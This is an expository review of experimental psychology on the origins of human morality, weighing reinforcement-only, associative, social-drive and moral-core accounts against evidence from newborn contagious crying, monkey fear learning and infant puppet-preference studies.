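# Innate predispositions or reinforcement alone: what experimental psychology shows about the origins of human morality

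## The question and the four answers to be tested

Philosophers asked how human morality begins long before experimental psychologists did. Newborns show no sign of moral concern, but most four-year-olds object when one child hurts another and can say why it is wrong. Rationalist philosophers such as Plato and Leibniz believed that people are born with some of their knowledge, while empiricists such as Locke and Hume traced all of it to experience. As the philosopher Peter Carruthers points out in *Innateness in Mind*, Darwin gave rationalists a natural explanation they had lacked, that selection acting on human ancestors could produce unlearned knowledge. The strictest empiricist view of morality is that reward and punishment produce all of it, acting on a child who at first cares only about things like food, warmth and pain. Experiments on infants and children bear on this view and three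 rivals.

When a woman she has never met begins to cry in a waiting room, an eighteen-month-old girl might stop playing, stare, walk over and hold out her toy bus.

Her history of rewards could explain this. Adults have smiled and cuddled her when she handed them things, and their smiles have come to matter to her because the same adults feed and warm her. She may instead have learned by association, without reward. Crying has accompanied her own misery since birth, so the sound now makes her miserable, and she links toys with the end of crying because her father hands her one when she cries. Or humans may inherit a tendency to notice and be troubled by another person's distress, and she has had to learn only to offer the bus. She might even be doing something closer to judging, acting on an inherited rough sense that easing someone's pain is good.

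She would reach out her arm under all four explanations, so watching her more closely will not show which one is correct. It would help to know what experiences she has had and how children with different experiences behave.

### What "innate" means

This report follows Carruthers in using "innate" to mean "unlearned", with learning understood broadly as any process that extracts information from sensory input according to some set of rules. An innate predisposition is a trait that develops without learning and biases what the learner attends to, feels or learns easily. Newborns' preference for face-like patterns is a likely example. *How to grow a self* cites evidence of a rudimentary form of this preference in fetuses, who have had almost no visual experience.

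Experience can change an unlearned reaction. Carruthers notes that bitter tastes are unpleasant without any learning, yet people come to enjoy them. So a finding that upbringing can change or even reverse a moral reaction does not show that upbringing created it.

Two other senses of the word compete with this one. Some philosophers call a trait innate if it develops in almost any environment. *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance* (Mallon and Weinberg, 2006) discusses a difficult case for this view, the belief that water is wet. Almost everyone comes to believe this, so it counts as innate under this definition, yet people plainly learn it. A child raised with orange juice instead of water would never form the belief. The definition can also exclude traits that are innate. Having ten fingers is a clear example of an innate trait, but thalidomide can prevent it if a fetus is exposed to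 the drug.

The dictionary sense of "innate", "present at birth", works less well. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, reject it because learning can happen before birth, and because much sexual and parental behaviour that most people would call innate appears only in adulthood. They also describe research showing that it can be hard to classify a trait as learned or unlearned. Mallard ducklings can recognise the call of adult mallards, but the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that they recognise it better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg, even though those calls differ in many ways from the adult's. The experience does not teach the duckling what an adult sounds like, but it is not just a background condition like oxygen either. A similar question arises in studies of how newborn babies react to crying, because a newborn has already heard itself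 cry.

To argue that a human trait is unlearned, Carruthers combines three kinds of evidence: natural selection would probably have favoured the trait, it appears reliably across many ways of life, and it appears early, when the infant has had little chance to learn it. None of these is proof. The evolutionary argument is the weakest taken alone, since a species can evolve to learn something. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* calls the inference from "this is an adaptation" to "this does not depend on learning" highly unreliable. Early appearance is the most direct evidence, provided that someone has checked what the infant had the chance to learn.

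### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

A behaviour can have both learned and unlearned parts, and the clearest demonstration comes from fear. People commonly develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but seldom of hammers or electrical outlets, which may be just as likely to hurt them. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that humans inherit a readiness to quickly learn fears of things that threatened their ancestors. Psychologists call this prepared learning. The idea is hard to test on people because almost every adult has already heard something bad about snakes.

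In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) trained 22 laboratory-raised monkeys with no experience of snakes or flowers to reach over an object in an open box for a treat. At first, the monkeys reached quickly whether the box held a wooden block, a toy snake or silk flowers. Then, over three to four weeks, each monkey watched twelve sessions of videotape in which other monkeys panicked. The filmed monkeys were reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, but the experimenters edited the video so that one group of watchers saw the panic directed at a toy snake and the other saw the same panic directed at flowers.

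Afterwards the snake group hesitated to reach past a toy snake and showed more signs of fear, such as clutching the cage or grimacing. The flower group reached past flowers as readily as before.

Cook and Mineka had checked whether flowers are just hard for monkeys to learn about. In a companion experiment, monkeys learned to use the videotaped flowers as cues for a reward about as fast as they learned to use the snakes. A further experiment, with 20 monkeys, addressed the possibility that a frightening film makes a monkey nervous of anything snake-like, whatever the film shows. Both groups saw a toy crocodile, a toy rabbit and the same amount of panic, but one group saw the panic paired with the crocodile and the other saw it paired with the rabbit. The first group came to fear the crocodile, while the second came to fear neither toy.

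These monkeys began without a fear of snakes, so the fear was not innate. They seem to have inherited a readiness to learn it from a frightened companion. Cook and Mineka admit that there is little direct evidence that snakes preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys, and less for crocodiles, and they could not say which feature of a rubber snake the monkeys were responding to. In people, support for prepared learning varies from study to study, according to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) review experiments that extend the idea to angry faces, a social signal. In these experiments, learned fear of snakes and of angry faces outlasted learned fear of flowers and happy faces once the unpleasant outcome had stopped.

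Inheritance could contribute to morality by making some rules easier to learn. A child might have no inborn rule against hurting people and still learn that rule far more easily than a rule about which shelf the cups go on.

### Why "reinforcement alone" is ambiguous

Reinforcement is a change in behaviour caused by the reward or punishment that follows it. A child who gets a biscuit for saying "please" says it more often. The biscuit is a primary reward, which means it is rewarding without prior learning. The term also covers outcomes that are punishing without prior learning, such as pain. The child also comes to prize the rustle of the biscuit packet because it has predicted biscuits. The rustle then has learned value, which formal models of reward learning represent as a number attached to each situation.

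Suppose a father's smile pleases his daughter only because smiles have come before food. The smile then gets its value from the food. If the food's value were also learned, it would have to come from something else, and so on. Learning could never start unless some outcomes mattered to the learner without any learning. Every reinforcement learner therefore needs some of these primary rewards, and even the strictest empiricist must accept that children inherit something.

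The claim that "morality comes from reinforcement alone" can therefore mean two different things. It can mean that reward learning is the only process involved, whatever the primary rewards are. A child who inherits a dislike of other people's sobbing, and learns to hand over toys because the sobbing then stops, fits that description. The claim can also mean that reward learning is the only process and that every primary reward is non-social, such as food, warmth or relief from pain. Only this stronger version conflicts with inherited concern for others. So the dispute is over which primary rewards humans inherit and whether any of them are social.

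It is hard to establish whether another person's distress is innately punishing or becomes so through experience. *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy* reports experiments in which participants learned to fear a cue by watching a demonstrator. Those who had deliberately heightened their empathy learned most, as measured by the sweat response of the skin. The conclusion was that another person's expression can serve the same function as a shock in ordinary fear conditioning. But anyone old enough to follow instructions about empathy has had years in which other people's alarm came shortly before trouble of their own, so their response to the expression could be inherited or learned. Cook and Mineka's monkeys, which were at least four years old, raise the same doubt. The panic on the tapes upset them, but the experiment was not designed to test whether that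 reaction was innate.

### Feeling, concern and helping

"She felt for him" can describe several states, and the theories under test treat them differently. Bulgarelli and Jones (2023) complain in *The typical and atypical development of empathy* that researchers often conflate these states. They spent 21 hours watching two-to-four-year-olds in a North London nursery, and some of the examples come from their notes.

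Emotional contagion means coming to feel what someone else feels, without necessarily understanding that the feeling is theirs. For example, a two-year-old girl in a nursery sat down beside a three-year-old boy who was wailing because he had wet himself. She began to cry too, but after a minute she stopped and went off to the sandpit.

Empathy, unlike contagion, means sharing or understanding another's emotional state while knowing that it is the other's. For example, a girl looks sad because her friend has lost a bear, and she knows the bear was her friend's. Three older children in the nursery walked up to a crying girl and looked sad. They may have felt empathy, but a sad face does not show whose sadness the child thinks it is.

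Sympathy, or empathic concern, is concern for another's welfare, whether or not one shares the other's feeling. A boy who likes dogs can be worried for a friend who is terrified of them. Personal distress can look similar, but it is upset at another's suffering that leads a person to seek relief for themselves, as when a child covers his ears and leaves because he cannot stand someone's crying.

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits another, whatever the motive. Bulgarelli and Jones saw one clear case of a child hugging a crying classmate. He joined in, smiling, when the teacher was already hugging her. He may have felt sorry for her or been copying the teacher. The girl with the toy bus behaved prosocially by this definition, though she could have acted out of personal distress if she had learned that toys make noise stop.

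### The four accounts

On the *reinforcement-only account*, morality comes from reward and punishment acting on a learner whose primary rewards are all non-social. This is the stronger of the two claims above.

On the *associative account*, general-purpose learning of associations and regularities produces moral feeling and judgment, with or without reward. Bulgarelli and Jones report that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed such an explanation for contagious crying. In her account, infants link the sound of their own cries with feeling bad, and other babies' cries then set off the same feeling.

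The *social-drive account* adds inherited social rewards, emotional reactions and attention biases that are specifically about other people and steer moral learning, much as the monkeys' bias steered their fear. This fits well with the psychologist William McDougall's 1908 definition of instinct, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) quotes. McDougall described an inherited disposition to notice a certain class of objects, to feel a particular emotion on noticing them, and to have an impulse to act, none of which requires a judgment of right and wrong.

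The *moral-core account* holds that infants inherit a rudimentary capacity to evaluate acts as good or bad, which the psychologist Kiley Hamlin has called an "innate moral core".

| Account | Age of onset | Effect of reward | Variation between cultures | Harsh rearing | Twin resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-only | After training in the act, or in acts like it | Large: behaviour grows with reward and fades without it | Wide, following what each community rewards | Children come to value whatever paid, cruelty included | Through general traits, such as sensitivity to reward |
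| Associative | Once enough pairings have built up, which for crying could be very soon | Useful but unnecessary; exposure matters more | Follows differences in what children see and hear | Others' distress comes to signal threat, so fear or anger displaces comfort | Through general traits, such as speed of learning |
| Social-drive | Reactions and attention early, rules and judgment later | Some helping occurs without outside reward | Similar early reactions, diverging norms | Concern survives, perhaps weakened or misdirected | Identical twins more alike in concern itself, if its inherited strength varies |
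| Moral-core | Preference for good acts in infancy, before any teaching of rules | Reward may change conduct without changing the evaluation | Same basic evaluations everywhere | Basic evaluations survive even where conduct suffers | None required, if everyone inherits the same core |

These predictions are tendencies, and a determined defender of any account could stretch it to fit an unwelcome result. Some columns also separate the accounts less well than they appear to. Early onset counts against the reinforcement-only account much more than against the associative one, because associations can form without anyone giving rewards. Similar behaviour in every culture may reflect similar experience, since people everywhere find that water is wet, and babies everywhere find that someone usually comes when they cry.

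Twin resemblance is the easiest to misread. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the *differences* between people that goes with genetic differences. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that heritability is distinct from innateness. Nearly everyone grows ten fingers without learning to, and many people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the trait can be innate even though differences in it owe little to genes. Likewise, a twin study could fail to detect an innate moral capacity that all humans share.

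Readers' own sense of what is plausible is also a poor guide here. *People's Intuitions About Innateness* (Berent, Platt and Sandoboe, 2019) reports eight experiments in which people thought knowledge less likely to be innate than feelings or sensory and motor abilities. The bias persisted when the experimenters presented the traits as innate. Before looking at the evidence, readers will therefore tend to find an inherited pang at someone's tears more believable than an inherited evaluation.

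### Is the question a false choice?

Some developmental psychologists would refuse to fill in the table. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, argue that researchers should stop sorting morality into innate and learned parts, because every step in development involves both genes and environment. The usual test for innateness is whether a trait appears without relevant experience. Researchers cannot run this test for morality, because almost any social interaction is relevant. People feed infants, comfort them and answer their cries from birth, and an infant without such experience would not develop at all.

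Dahl and Killen offer a constructivist view in place of the dichotomy. Children build their morality by interpreting and evaluating what happens between people, and they sometimes end up rejecting the norms of the adults around them, which is hard to explain for any theory that reduces moral development to compliance. Dahl and Killen also insist on defining morality, which they take to be norms about how people ought to treat one another, concerning welfare, rights, fairness and justice. By that definition, the girl with the bus has not yet done anything moral, whatever she felt. She has shown a precursor of morality, and children make real judgments of right and wrong only later, by about age four.

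Much of this objection is right. "Is morality innate?" is a bad question, partly because a feeling, a helpful act and a judgment may have different origins. But the objection does not apply to narrower claims about what the learner must start with. Cook and Mineka's monkeys needed both genes and an environment, like all animals. Yet both groups watched the same panic, so the difference in what they learned revealed a bias in what they could learn. Constructivism raises the same issue, because a child must construct her morality from something. It remains to be determined whether she starts with a reaction to other people's pain or only to her own.

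Dahl and Killen's point about experience limits how such claims can be tested. Biologists once raised songbirds in isolation and called the song innate if the bird sang it anyway. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that these experiments show only that the withheld experiences were unnecessary. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the field Lehrman was attacking, came to agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Researchers cannot withhold all social life from a child, but they can find children whom nobody has praised for a particular kind of help, or whose parents hit them for crying, and see what they do. They can also test day-old babies, who have had no moral training but have already heard themselves cry.

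## Babies who cry when other babies cry

Newborns tend to cry when they hear another baby crying. Psychologists Charlotte Bühler and Hildegard Hetzer described this in 1928, and researchers now call it contagious crying. It appears within three days of birth, before a baby has had much chance to learn about other people, so psychologists often cite it as evidence that humans inherit a capacity to feel what others feel.

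### The newborn experiments

Marvin Simner published one of the first controlled studies in 1971. He played recordings to three-day-old babies, who cried most when they heard the cry of a baby about their own age. They cried less at white noise (a steady hiss), an artificial cry or the cry of an older infant, according to *Contagious Crying Revisited* (2025) by Vreden, Renner and colleagues. In studies like Simner's, which used recordings of four to six minutes, babies often became upset, but only after two or three minutes.

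Abraham Sagi and Martin Hoffman confirmed the effect in 1976, finding that a real cry upset newborns more than other sounds of the same loudness. They interpreted this reaction as empathic and titled their paper "Empathic distress in the newborn".

In 1982 Grace Martin and Russell Clark found that newborns who were calm at the start cried much more at another newborn's cry than at an older infant's. The cries of an infant chimpanzee also had less effect, and recordings of a baby's own crying upset it less than the cries of other newborns did. But according to Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), Simner had some evidence that newborns seemed to cry more at their own recorded cries than at another baby's.

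Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999), in *Can Newborns discriminate between their own cry and the cry of another*, returned to this comparison with subtler measures. They played 20 awake newborns either their own cry or another newborn's, and recorded their facial expressions and how fast they sucked on a dummy. The babies who heard another newborn looked distressed more often and for longer, and their sucking slowed in the first minute. Another 20 newborns, tested asleep, reacted similarly, but later and more weakly.

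These results looked like good evidence for inborn empathy. The babies were only days old, and loudness could not explain their crying, because equally loud noises had less effect. If a baby also reacts more to another's cry than to its own, it must in some sense be able to tell them apart. *Is Empathy Learned--or Are We Born with It?* (2012) gives the common reading, that newborns have a hard-wired orientation towards other people's feelings. The evolutionary explanation was that mammals who became distressed rather than aggressive at another's distress would have looked after their young better and picked up warnings of danger sooner.

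Hoffman made contagious crying the first stage of an influential theory of how empathy develops. As Davidov (2020) explains in *Caring babies*, this stage covers roughly the first year and consists of distress that infants feel on their own behalf, with concern for the other person coming later. So even on the reading most favourable to inheritance, contagious crying is emotional contagion and perhaps personal distress. It does not support the moral-core account, because a baby who cries on hearing another baby cry has not judged anything to be bad.

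### Perhaps crying is just a horrible noise

Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017) argued in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?* that newborns may be responding to acoustic features of cries that have nothing to do with emotion. The sound of fingernails on a blackboard, for example, makes adults sweat even though it doesn't convey anyone's distress. In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019) cite research in which adults rated the unpleasantness of 75 sounds on a scale from 0 to 9. A knife scraping on a bottle was rated worst, at 8.1, and a baby's cry came 25th, at 5.9. White noise is therefore a weak control, because it can be as loud as a cry but much less unpleasant.

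Adults feel for a crying eight-month-old, but newborns stay fairly calm when they hear an older infant cry. This is odd if newborns detect distress in a cry and share it. Heyes adds that there is no obvious reason why natural selection would produce empathy that excludes older infants. Ruffman and colleagues suggest that newborns' cries are acoustically different from older infants' and more unpleasant to newborns.

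That suggestion is only a guess, and the evidence fits it badly. Newborn cries are lower in pitch than those of older infants, but the adults who rated the 75 sounds generally disliked higher-frequency ones more, so newborns would have to be bothered by something other than what bothers adults. The objection also does not explain by itself why a baby's own cry should upset it less than another newborn's, since both should be about equally unpleasant. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf suggest that novelty explains the difference. As Heyes points out, the babies in Martin and Clark's experiment had produced and heard their "own" cry just 30 seconds before the test, while the other baby's cry was new to them. White noise was presumably new to them too and had little effect, though novelty might still make a cry more upsetting without being upsetting in itself.

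Ruffman and colleagues tested the idea directly in 2019, though on toddlers. They showed 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults four one-minute videos: an infant crying, an infant laughing, an infant babbling, and an infant with a neutral face accompanied by white noise. The noise rose and fell in pitch somewhat as the infants' voices did. Each toddler sat on the lap of a parent, who wore a blindfold and headphones so that the child could not take cues from the parent's reaction. Coders who did not know which video was playing rated the viewer's face for happiness and sadness every three seconds.

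Toddlers looked happier during the laughing video than during any other, so they could pick up at least one emotion from a screen. But they reacted no differently to crying than to white noise, while adults looked clearly less happy during the crying. Ruffman and colleagues concluded that the toddlers were responding to an unpleasant sound and that the experiment gave no evidence of empathy at that age.

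The ratings make such conclusions risky, because the toddlers hardly reacted to either sound. Their average sadness was 1.05 for both crying and white noise, on a scale where 1 means no expression at all. A statistical test favoured the view that the two reactions were the same, but they would also be the same if a minute of video was too mild to upset a two-year-old. Adults also reacted only slightly, averaging 1.25 for crying. And two-year-olds have had plenty of time to learn to keep calm, so even a solid null result at that age would be weak evidence about newborns.

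### A siren, a thermal camera and 313 infants

Vreden and colleagues tried to answer the acoustic objection by using a better control sound and a measure that does not depend on visible distress. They tested 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months: 203 in the Ugandan city of Mbarara, 53 in Budongo in rural western Uganda, and 57 in north-east England. They knew of no earlier study of contagious crying outside Western populations.

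Each infant sat on its mother's lap and watched bubbles rise on a screen for a minute while a sound played. The sound was an infant crying, laughing or babbling, or an artificial siren that the researchers had edited to match the crying's changes in loudness. They prepared four versions of each sound, in case infants were reacting to one peculiar recording. Every infant heard crying and one of the other three sounds, with a break in between. The mothers had their ears covered.

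An infrared camera filmed each infant's nose, because emotional arousal changes blood flow under the skin and therefore the skin's temperature. Coders also rated the infants' frowns, whimpers and cries from 0 to 3, and did the same for smiles and giggles when the sound was laughter.

Infants' nose temperature changed about a quarter of a degree more in response to crying than to the siren, and about an eighth of a degree more than to babbling. Infants also showed more visible distress at crying than at the siren, but the difference was only 0.16 points on the three-point scale. They showed visible emotion in about half of the crying and laughing trials. The infants whose temperature changed most were not especially likely to look upset.

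The siren result makes it unlikely that infants of this age react to crying only because its volume swells and drops in an unpleasant way. But although the researchers matched the pattern of loudness, a siren differs from a cry in other ways, such as timbre, so acoustics could still explain the reaction. Laughter is not unpleasant, yet it changed nose temperature more than the siren did, so infants seem to be roused by something about emotional human voices. But laughter changed it about as much as crying did, and the temperature went up in some infants and down in others whichever they heard. Vreden and colleagues accept that the camera measures arousal and cannot distinguish pleasant from unpleasant. The evidence that the infants caught *distress* therefore comes from their faces and voices, where the effect was small.

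Vreden and colleagues expected Ugandan infants to show less emotion than British infants, because earlier research had found that mothers in rural African communities prefer inexpressive babies. But the infants' visible reactions did not differ between sites. British infants had larger temperature changes in response to all the sounds, including the siren. The researchers suspect that Ugandan infants, who live in larger households with more children, are more used to noise.

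These findings cannot show that contagion is unlearned, because a ten-month-old has been crying, and hearing itself cry, for ten months. The agreement between Uganda and England does not rule out learning, since babies in both places have had that experience. Vreden and colleagues describe bodily contagion as automatic and therefore unlikely to depend on culture, but a reaction can be both automatic and learned, as when literate adults cannot look at a word in their own language without reading it.

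### How a baby could learn to catch feelings

Heyes believes that contagion comes from this experience. Her theory, Learned Matching, is the most developed version of the associative account. She does not deny that genes contribute to empathy, and she assumes that babies feel and express distress. She thinks experience creates the match between one person's emotion and another's, so that someone's sadness produces sadness in the observer rather than pleasure or nothing.

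Crying is the simplest case. In her first days, a baby repeatedly hears herself cry while she is hungry and distressed, and she comes to associate the sound with the feeling. A similar cry from another baby is then enough to make her cry too. Heyes calls this way of learning self-stimulation, and it needs no other person.

Facial expressions are harder to explain, because a baby cannot see her own face. Heyes proposes two ways she could still learn to connect expressions with feelings. One is synchronous emotion, in which two people react alike to the same event. For example, a slamming door may frighten both the baby and the person she is looking at, so she sees a frightened face while she is frightened herself. The other is mirroring by caregivers, who copy a baby's expressions back to her. When her father makes a sad face because she is miserable, she learns to associate sad faces with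 feeling miserable.

Adults often copy babies. Heyes cites studies in which Western infants spent about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. Their behaviour matched about once a minute, and in 79 per cent of cases the adult was copying the infant. Mothers mirrored anger and sadness as well as happiness.

A child learns this link through classical conditioning, the process by which a dog comes to salivate at a bell. Conditioning can link another person's feeling to a different feeling in the child as easily as to the same one. If a child regularly felt pleasure when others were in pain, she would learn in the same way to enjoy their pain. Later experience can weaken what a person has learned through conditioning, which matters for theories of value learning.

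A defender of the reinforcement-only account might argue that reinforcement explains part of this behavior. A baby hears her own crying whenever it brings her milk, so she may learn to cry whenever she hears crying because doing so has been rewarded. None of the four newborn experiments rules this out.

### The evidence for learned matching

If Heyes is right, a newborn has learned from her own crying, which would explain the puzzle about older infants' cries. Another newborn's cry sounds more like her own than an older baby's does, and chimpanzee cries, computer-generated cries and white noise are less similar still. Simner's tentative evidence that babies cry most at recordings of their own cries also fits, since those recordings are closest to the sound they learned from.

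Experiments on rodents provide more direct support. Rats and mice that watch another animal receive an electric shock freeze and squeak, but only if they have received shocks themselves. This is what we would expect if the signs of pain can affect an animal only after it has felt pain while making or hearing them. The finding would be weaker evidence if earlier shocks merely made the animals easier to startle.

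For evidence in people, Heyes relies on a 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues. They repeatedly paired the sight of another person's distress with either an unpleasant or a pleasant experience for the observer. Observers whose experience matched the other person's became more responsive to that person's emotions. After just 16 trials, those whose experience didn't match became indifferent or reacted in ways that Englis and colleagues described as envious and sadistic. This shows that experience can redirect contagion in adults, as it can redirect the dislike of bitter tastes, but it doesn't show that experience created contagion in the first place.

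Newborns also seem unable to match what they see. Psychologists believed for decades that newborns imitate facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue, which would require an unlearned link between seeing a face move and moving one's own. Heyes cites a study that followed more than 100 infants from one to nine weeks of age, tested them on 11 gestures, and found no evidence of imitation in newborns. So newborns reliably match only sounds, which they can learn to do by hearing themselves.

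Recent work on newborn brains is compatible with her view. In *Do babies perceive cries as speech?* (2026), Lucarini, de la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues played French cries and French sentences to 25 newborns aged one to four days and measured their brain oxygen levels with light sensors in a cap. A region on the right side of the brain responded more to cries than to speech. Italian adults who knew no French showed the opposite pattern. The babies had heard speech since well before birth but cries only since birth, so familiarity should have produced a stronger response to speech. Lucarini and colleagues think the babies responded more to cries because newborns make that sound themselves. Two days of crying may have been enough to create this stronger response, or the babies may have been born with it.

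They also had to exclude 22 other newborns for fussing or crying, which they attribute to contagion. That is plausible, but newborns fuss for many reasons, and we can't tell from the number of exclusions which newborns fussed because of the cries.

### The evidence against it

The biggest difficulty for Heyes is that babies were less upset by their own cries than by another newborn's, both in Martin and Clark's experiment and in that of Dondi and colleagues. Her theory implies that a baby's own cry should be the best possible trigger. Heyes attributes the difference to novelty, as Ruffman and his colleagues did. It may also help her case, though she does not mention it, that people hear their own voices partly through the bones of the skull. This is why recordings of oneself sound wrong, and it means that a recording of a baby's cry is not quite the sound the baby learned from. Still, Heyes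 needs an extra assumption to explain two of the four main experiments, which weakens her claim that those experiments support her theory.

Newborns also react to emotion in speech, which they cannot have learned from their own voices because they do not talk. *First Sounds of Emotion*, published in 2026, reports that 43 newborns sucked less while hearing sad or neutral speech than while hearing happy speech. They might have learned this in the womb, where they heard their mothers speak for months and perhaps felt some bodily effects of their mothers' moods. Babies whose mothers had more depressive traits responded less to the sad and neutral voices, which could reflect either experience or inheritance. The newborns responded alike to sad and neutral speech, so they may have been reacting to cheerfulness rather than sorrow.

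Heyes notes that children of depressed mothers receive less mirroring and grow up less empathic, and she takes this as a sign that mirroring builds empathy. But *Depressed Mothers’ Newborns Show Less Discrimination of Other Newborns’ Cry Sounds* describes a difference already present in newborns. When they heard other babies cry, newborns of mothers who were not depressed sucked more slowly and their heart rates slowed, while newborns of depressed mothers showed neither change. These babies had hardly had time to miss out on mirroring. Something about the pregnancy, or genes that mother and child share, could account for both the early difference and the later one.

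Heyes also predicts that contagion will vary markedly between cultures, depending on how much adults mirror their babies. Vreden and colleagues found the same pattern of reactions to the different sounds in all three places. This is only weak evidence against Heyes's prediction, because infants everywhere can learn about crying from their own voices. A fairer test would use silent films of faces, because infants depend on other people to learn about facial expressions.

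### What would separate learning from inheritance

Researchers can't stop newborns from crying to see whether this changes how they react to other babies' cries. But babies differ in how much they cry, and a recorder in the cot could measure this from birth. If Heyes is right, a two-day-old who has cried for five hours should react more strongly to another baby's cry than one who has cried for only one hour. If the link is inherited, the amount of crying should make little difference. Researchers would also need to play the babies a matched siren, because an irritable baby may cry more at everything.

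Some infants are born deaf and later receive cochlear implants, which give them a sense of sound. Until then, they have cried in distress for months without hearing themselves. Researchers could play them cries and matched sirens soon after the implants are switched on. If the cries distressed the infants but the sirens did not, that would be very hard for Heyes to explain. If the infants stayed calm, the result would be harder to interpret, because months of silence might have damaged an inherited response, or the sounds might at first be too strange to recognise.

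A third possibility is that babies have to learn this link but are born ready to learn it faster than other links. Heyes considers this and says she has found no evidence of such a bias. Cook and Mineka's work with monkeys suggests how to look for one. Experimenters could first check that neither an older infant's cry nor a siren upset the newborns. Then, whenever a newborn cried, a speaker in the cot would add one of these sounds, the cry for some babies and the siren for others. A few days later, the experimenters would play the same sound alone while the baby was calm. Ordinary association should make both sounds upsetting at about the same rate, provided they were equally unlike the baby's own cry. If the older infant's cry became upsetting much sooner, newborns would have a bias toward learning about voices, like the monkeys' bias toward learning about snakes.

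## Infants choosing between a helper and a hinderer

The main evidence for the moral-core account comes from puppet shows. An infant watches one puppet help a stranger and another get in the stranger's way, and researchers then see which puppet the infant prefers. The first results were very strong. In 2025, however, a group of 37 laboratories reported that they had repeated the best-known of these experiments and found no preference.

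### The hill experiment

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom introduced the experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants watched a show whose main character, the climber, was a red wooden circle with googly eyes. According to the paper's description, reproduced in MindBlog (2007), the climber tried twice to get up a hill and fell back each time. On its third attempt, either a helper bumped it up the hill or a hinderer bumped it down. Infants watched these two endings repeatedly until their attention had dropped by a set amount. Psychologists call this habituation and take it as a sign that an infant has absorbed what it is seeing. An experimenter then offered the infant a choice between the helper and the hinderer.

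All 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If infants reached at random, all 12 six-month-olds would choose the helper in about one of every 4,000 experiments.

To check whether infants simply liked things that push upwards, the researchers showed other infants the same pushing, but replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Those infants had no preference between the upward pusher and the downward one. In another experiment, infants chose between one of the original characters and a neutral one that had neither helped nor hindered. They preferred the helper to the neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

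Neither puppet had ever helped or hurt the infants themselves. Hamlin and her colleagues, in a passage Goldman quotes in *origins of morality puppet show style*, call the infant an "unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party", and say that the infants' evaluations share this feature with real moral judgments. The infants' lack of involvement also makes the finding awkward for the reinforcement-only account, since nobody had rewarded them for choosing helpers. A defender of that account would have to say that the infants had already learned, from people at home, that those who help others are good to be near.

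### From puppets to a moral core

Hamlin (2013) made this preference part of an evolutionary argument in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*. Unrelated people gain a great deal by cooperating, but cooperation collapses if cheats can benefit without contributing. Hamlin argues that a cooperative species therefore needs individuals who care about and help others, recognise and dislike those who don't, and are willing to punish them. If these tendencies evolved through natural selection, they should appear in infants who have had little opportunity to learn them, and Hamlin believes they do.

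Hamlin supports the first tendency with evidence from contagious crying and toddlers' own helping, and the second with the hill experiment and two later versions of it. In one of these later versions, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and another either helps or slams the box shut. In the other, a puppet drops a ball, and another either gives it back or takes it away. She reports that in every study at least 75 per cent of infants preferred the helper, from about four and a half months, when they can first reach for things. Three-month-olds cannot reach, so she measured where they looked, and found that they avoided looking at hinderers more than they sought out helpers.

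The box and ball shows had a control like the one in the hill experiment. A mechanical claw replaced the struggling puppet, and the other puppets opened the box or returned the ball exactly as before. Infants did not prefer the puppets that did this for the claw. Hamlin takes this to mean that the infants were evaluating what the puppets did to someone with a goal, rather than the physical movements.

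One of these experiments tested whether ten-month-olds care about what a helper knows. A puppet repeatedly chose one toy over another while two other puppets watched. It then lost access to both toys. One watcher lifted a door that let the puppet reach the toy it liked, and the other lifted a door that let it reach the toy it had avoided. The two watchers made the same movement, but infants strongly preferred the one who gave access to the favourite toy. That preference vanished when the door-lifters had been offstage during the puppet's earlier choices and so could not have known which toy it liked. It also vanished when only one toy had been available earlier, so the puppet had never shown a preference.

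A liking for a particular movement or outcome doesn't easily explain this result. If the result is right, ten-month-olds distinguish someone who means to help from someone who helps without meaning to. But they may have learned to do this by watching people in their first ten months.

Hamlin's evidence for punishment includes toddlers taking things away from a puppet that had hindered another. Infants as young as five months also preferred a puppet that harmed a hinderer to one that helped the hinderer. Most of those infants were first-born, and Hamlin presumes that many had never seen anyone punished.

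This part of Hamlin's evidence can also count against her conclusion. She reports that infants prefer puppets who hinder, rather than help, a puppet unlike the infants themselves. The infants may be following a rule like "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", which Hamlin suggests could also explain why they like those who harm hinderers. The rule would help a member of a cooperative group, and it might well be inherited. But an infant who follows it is picking allies, and may have no view about whether an act was good or bad. This behavior fits the social-drive account at least as well as the moral-core account.

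Hamlin also uses "innate" to mean something looser than "unlearned". The moral core she proposes consists of whatever emerges without specific experiences, such as being helped in a particular way, seeing others helped in that way, or being taught which acts are wrong. An infant's preference could meet this condition and still be learned from other experiences. For example, the infant might have learned from ordinary life that people who look at something usually get it, and come to like events that turn out as expected.

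### The climber's bounce

In 2012 Damian Scarf and three colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the infants might have been responding to something with no social meaning. In the original show, the climber bounced as if pleased when it reached the top of the hill, but it did not bounce after the hinderer had pushed it down. Infants enjoy watching things bounce, so they might have reached for the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. Scarf later co-wrote the paper that questioned, on similar grounds, whether infants experience emotional contagion.

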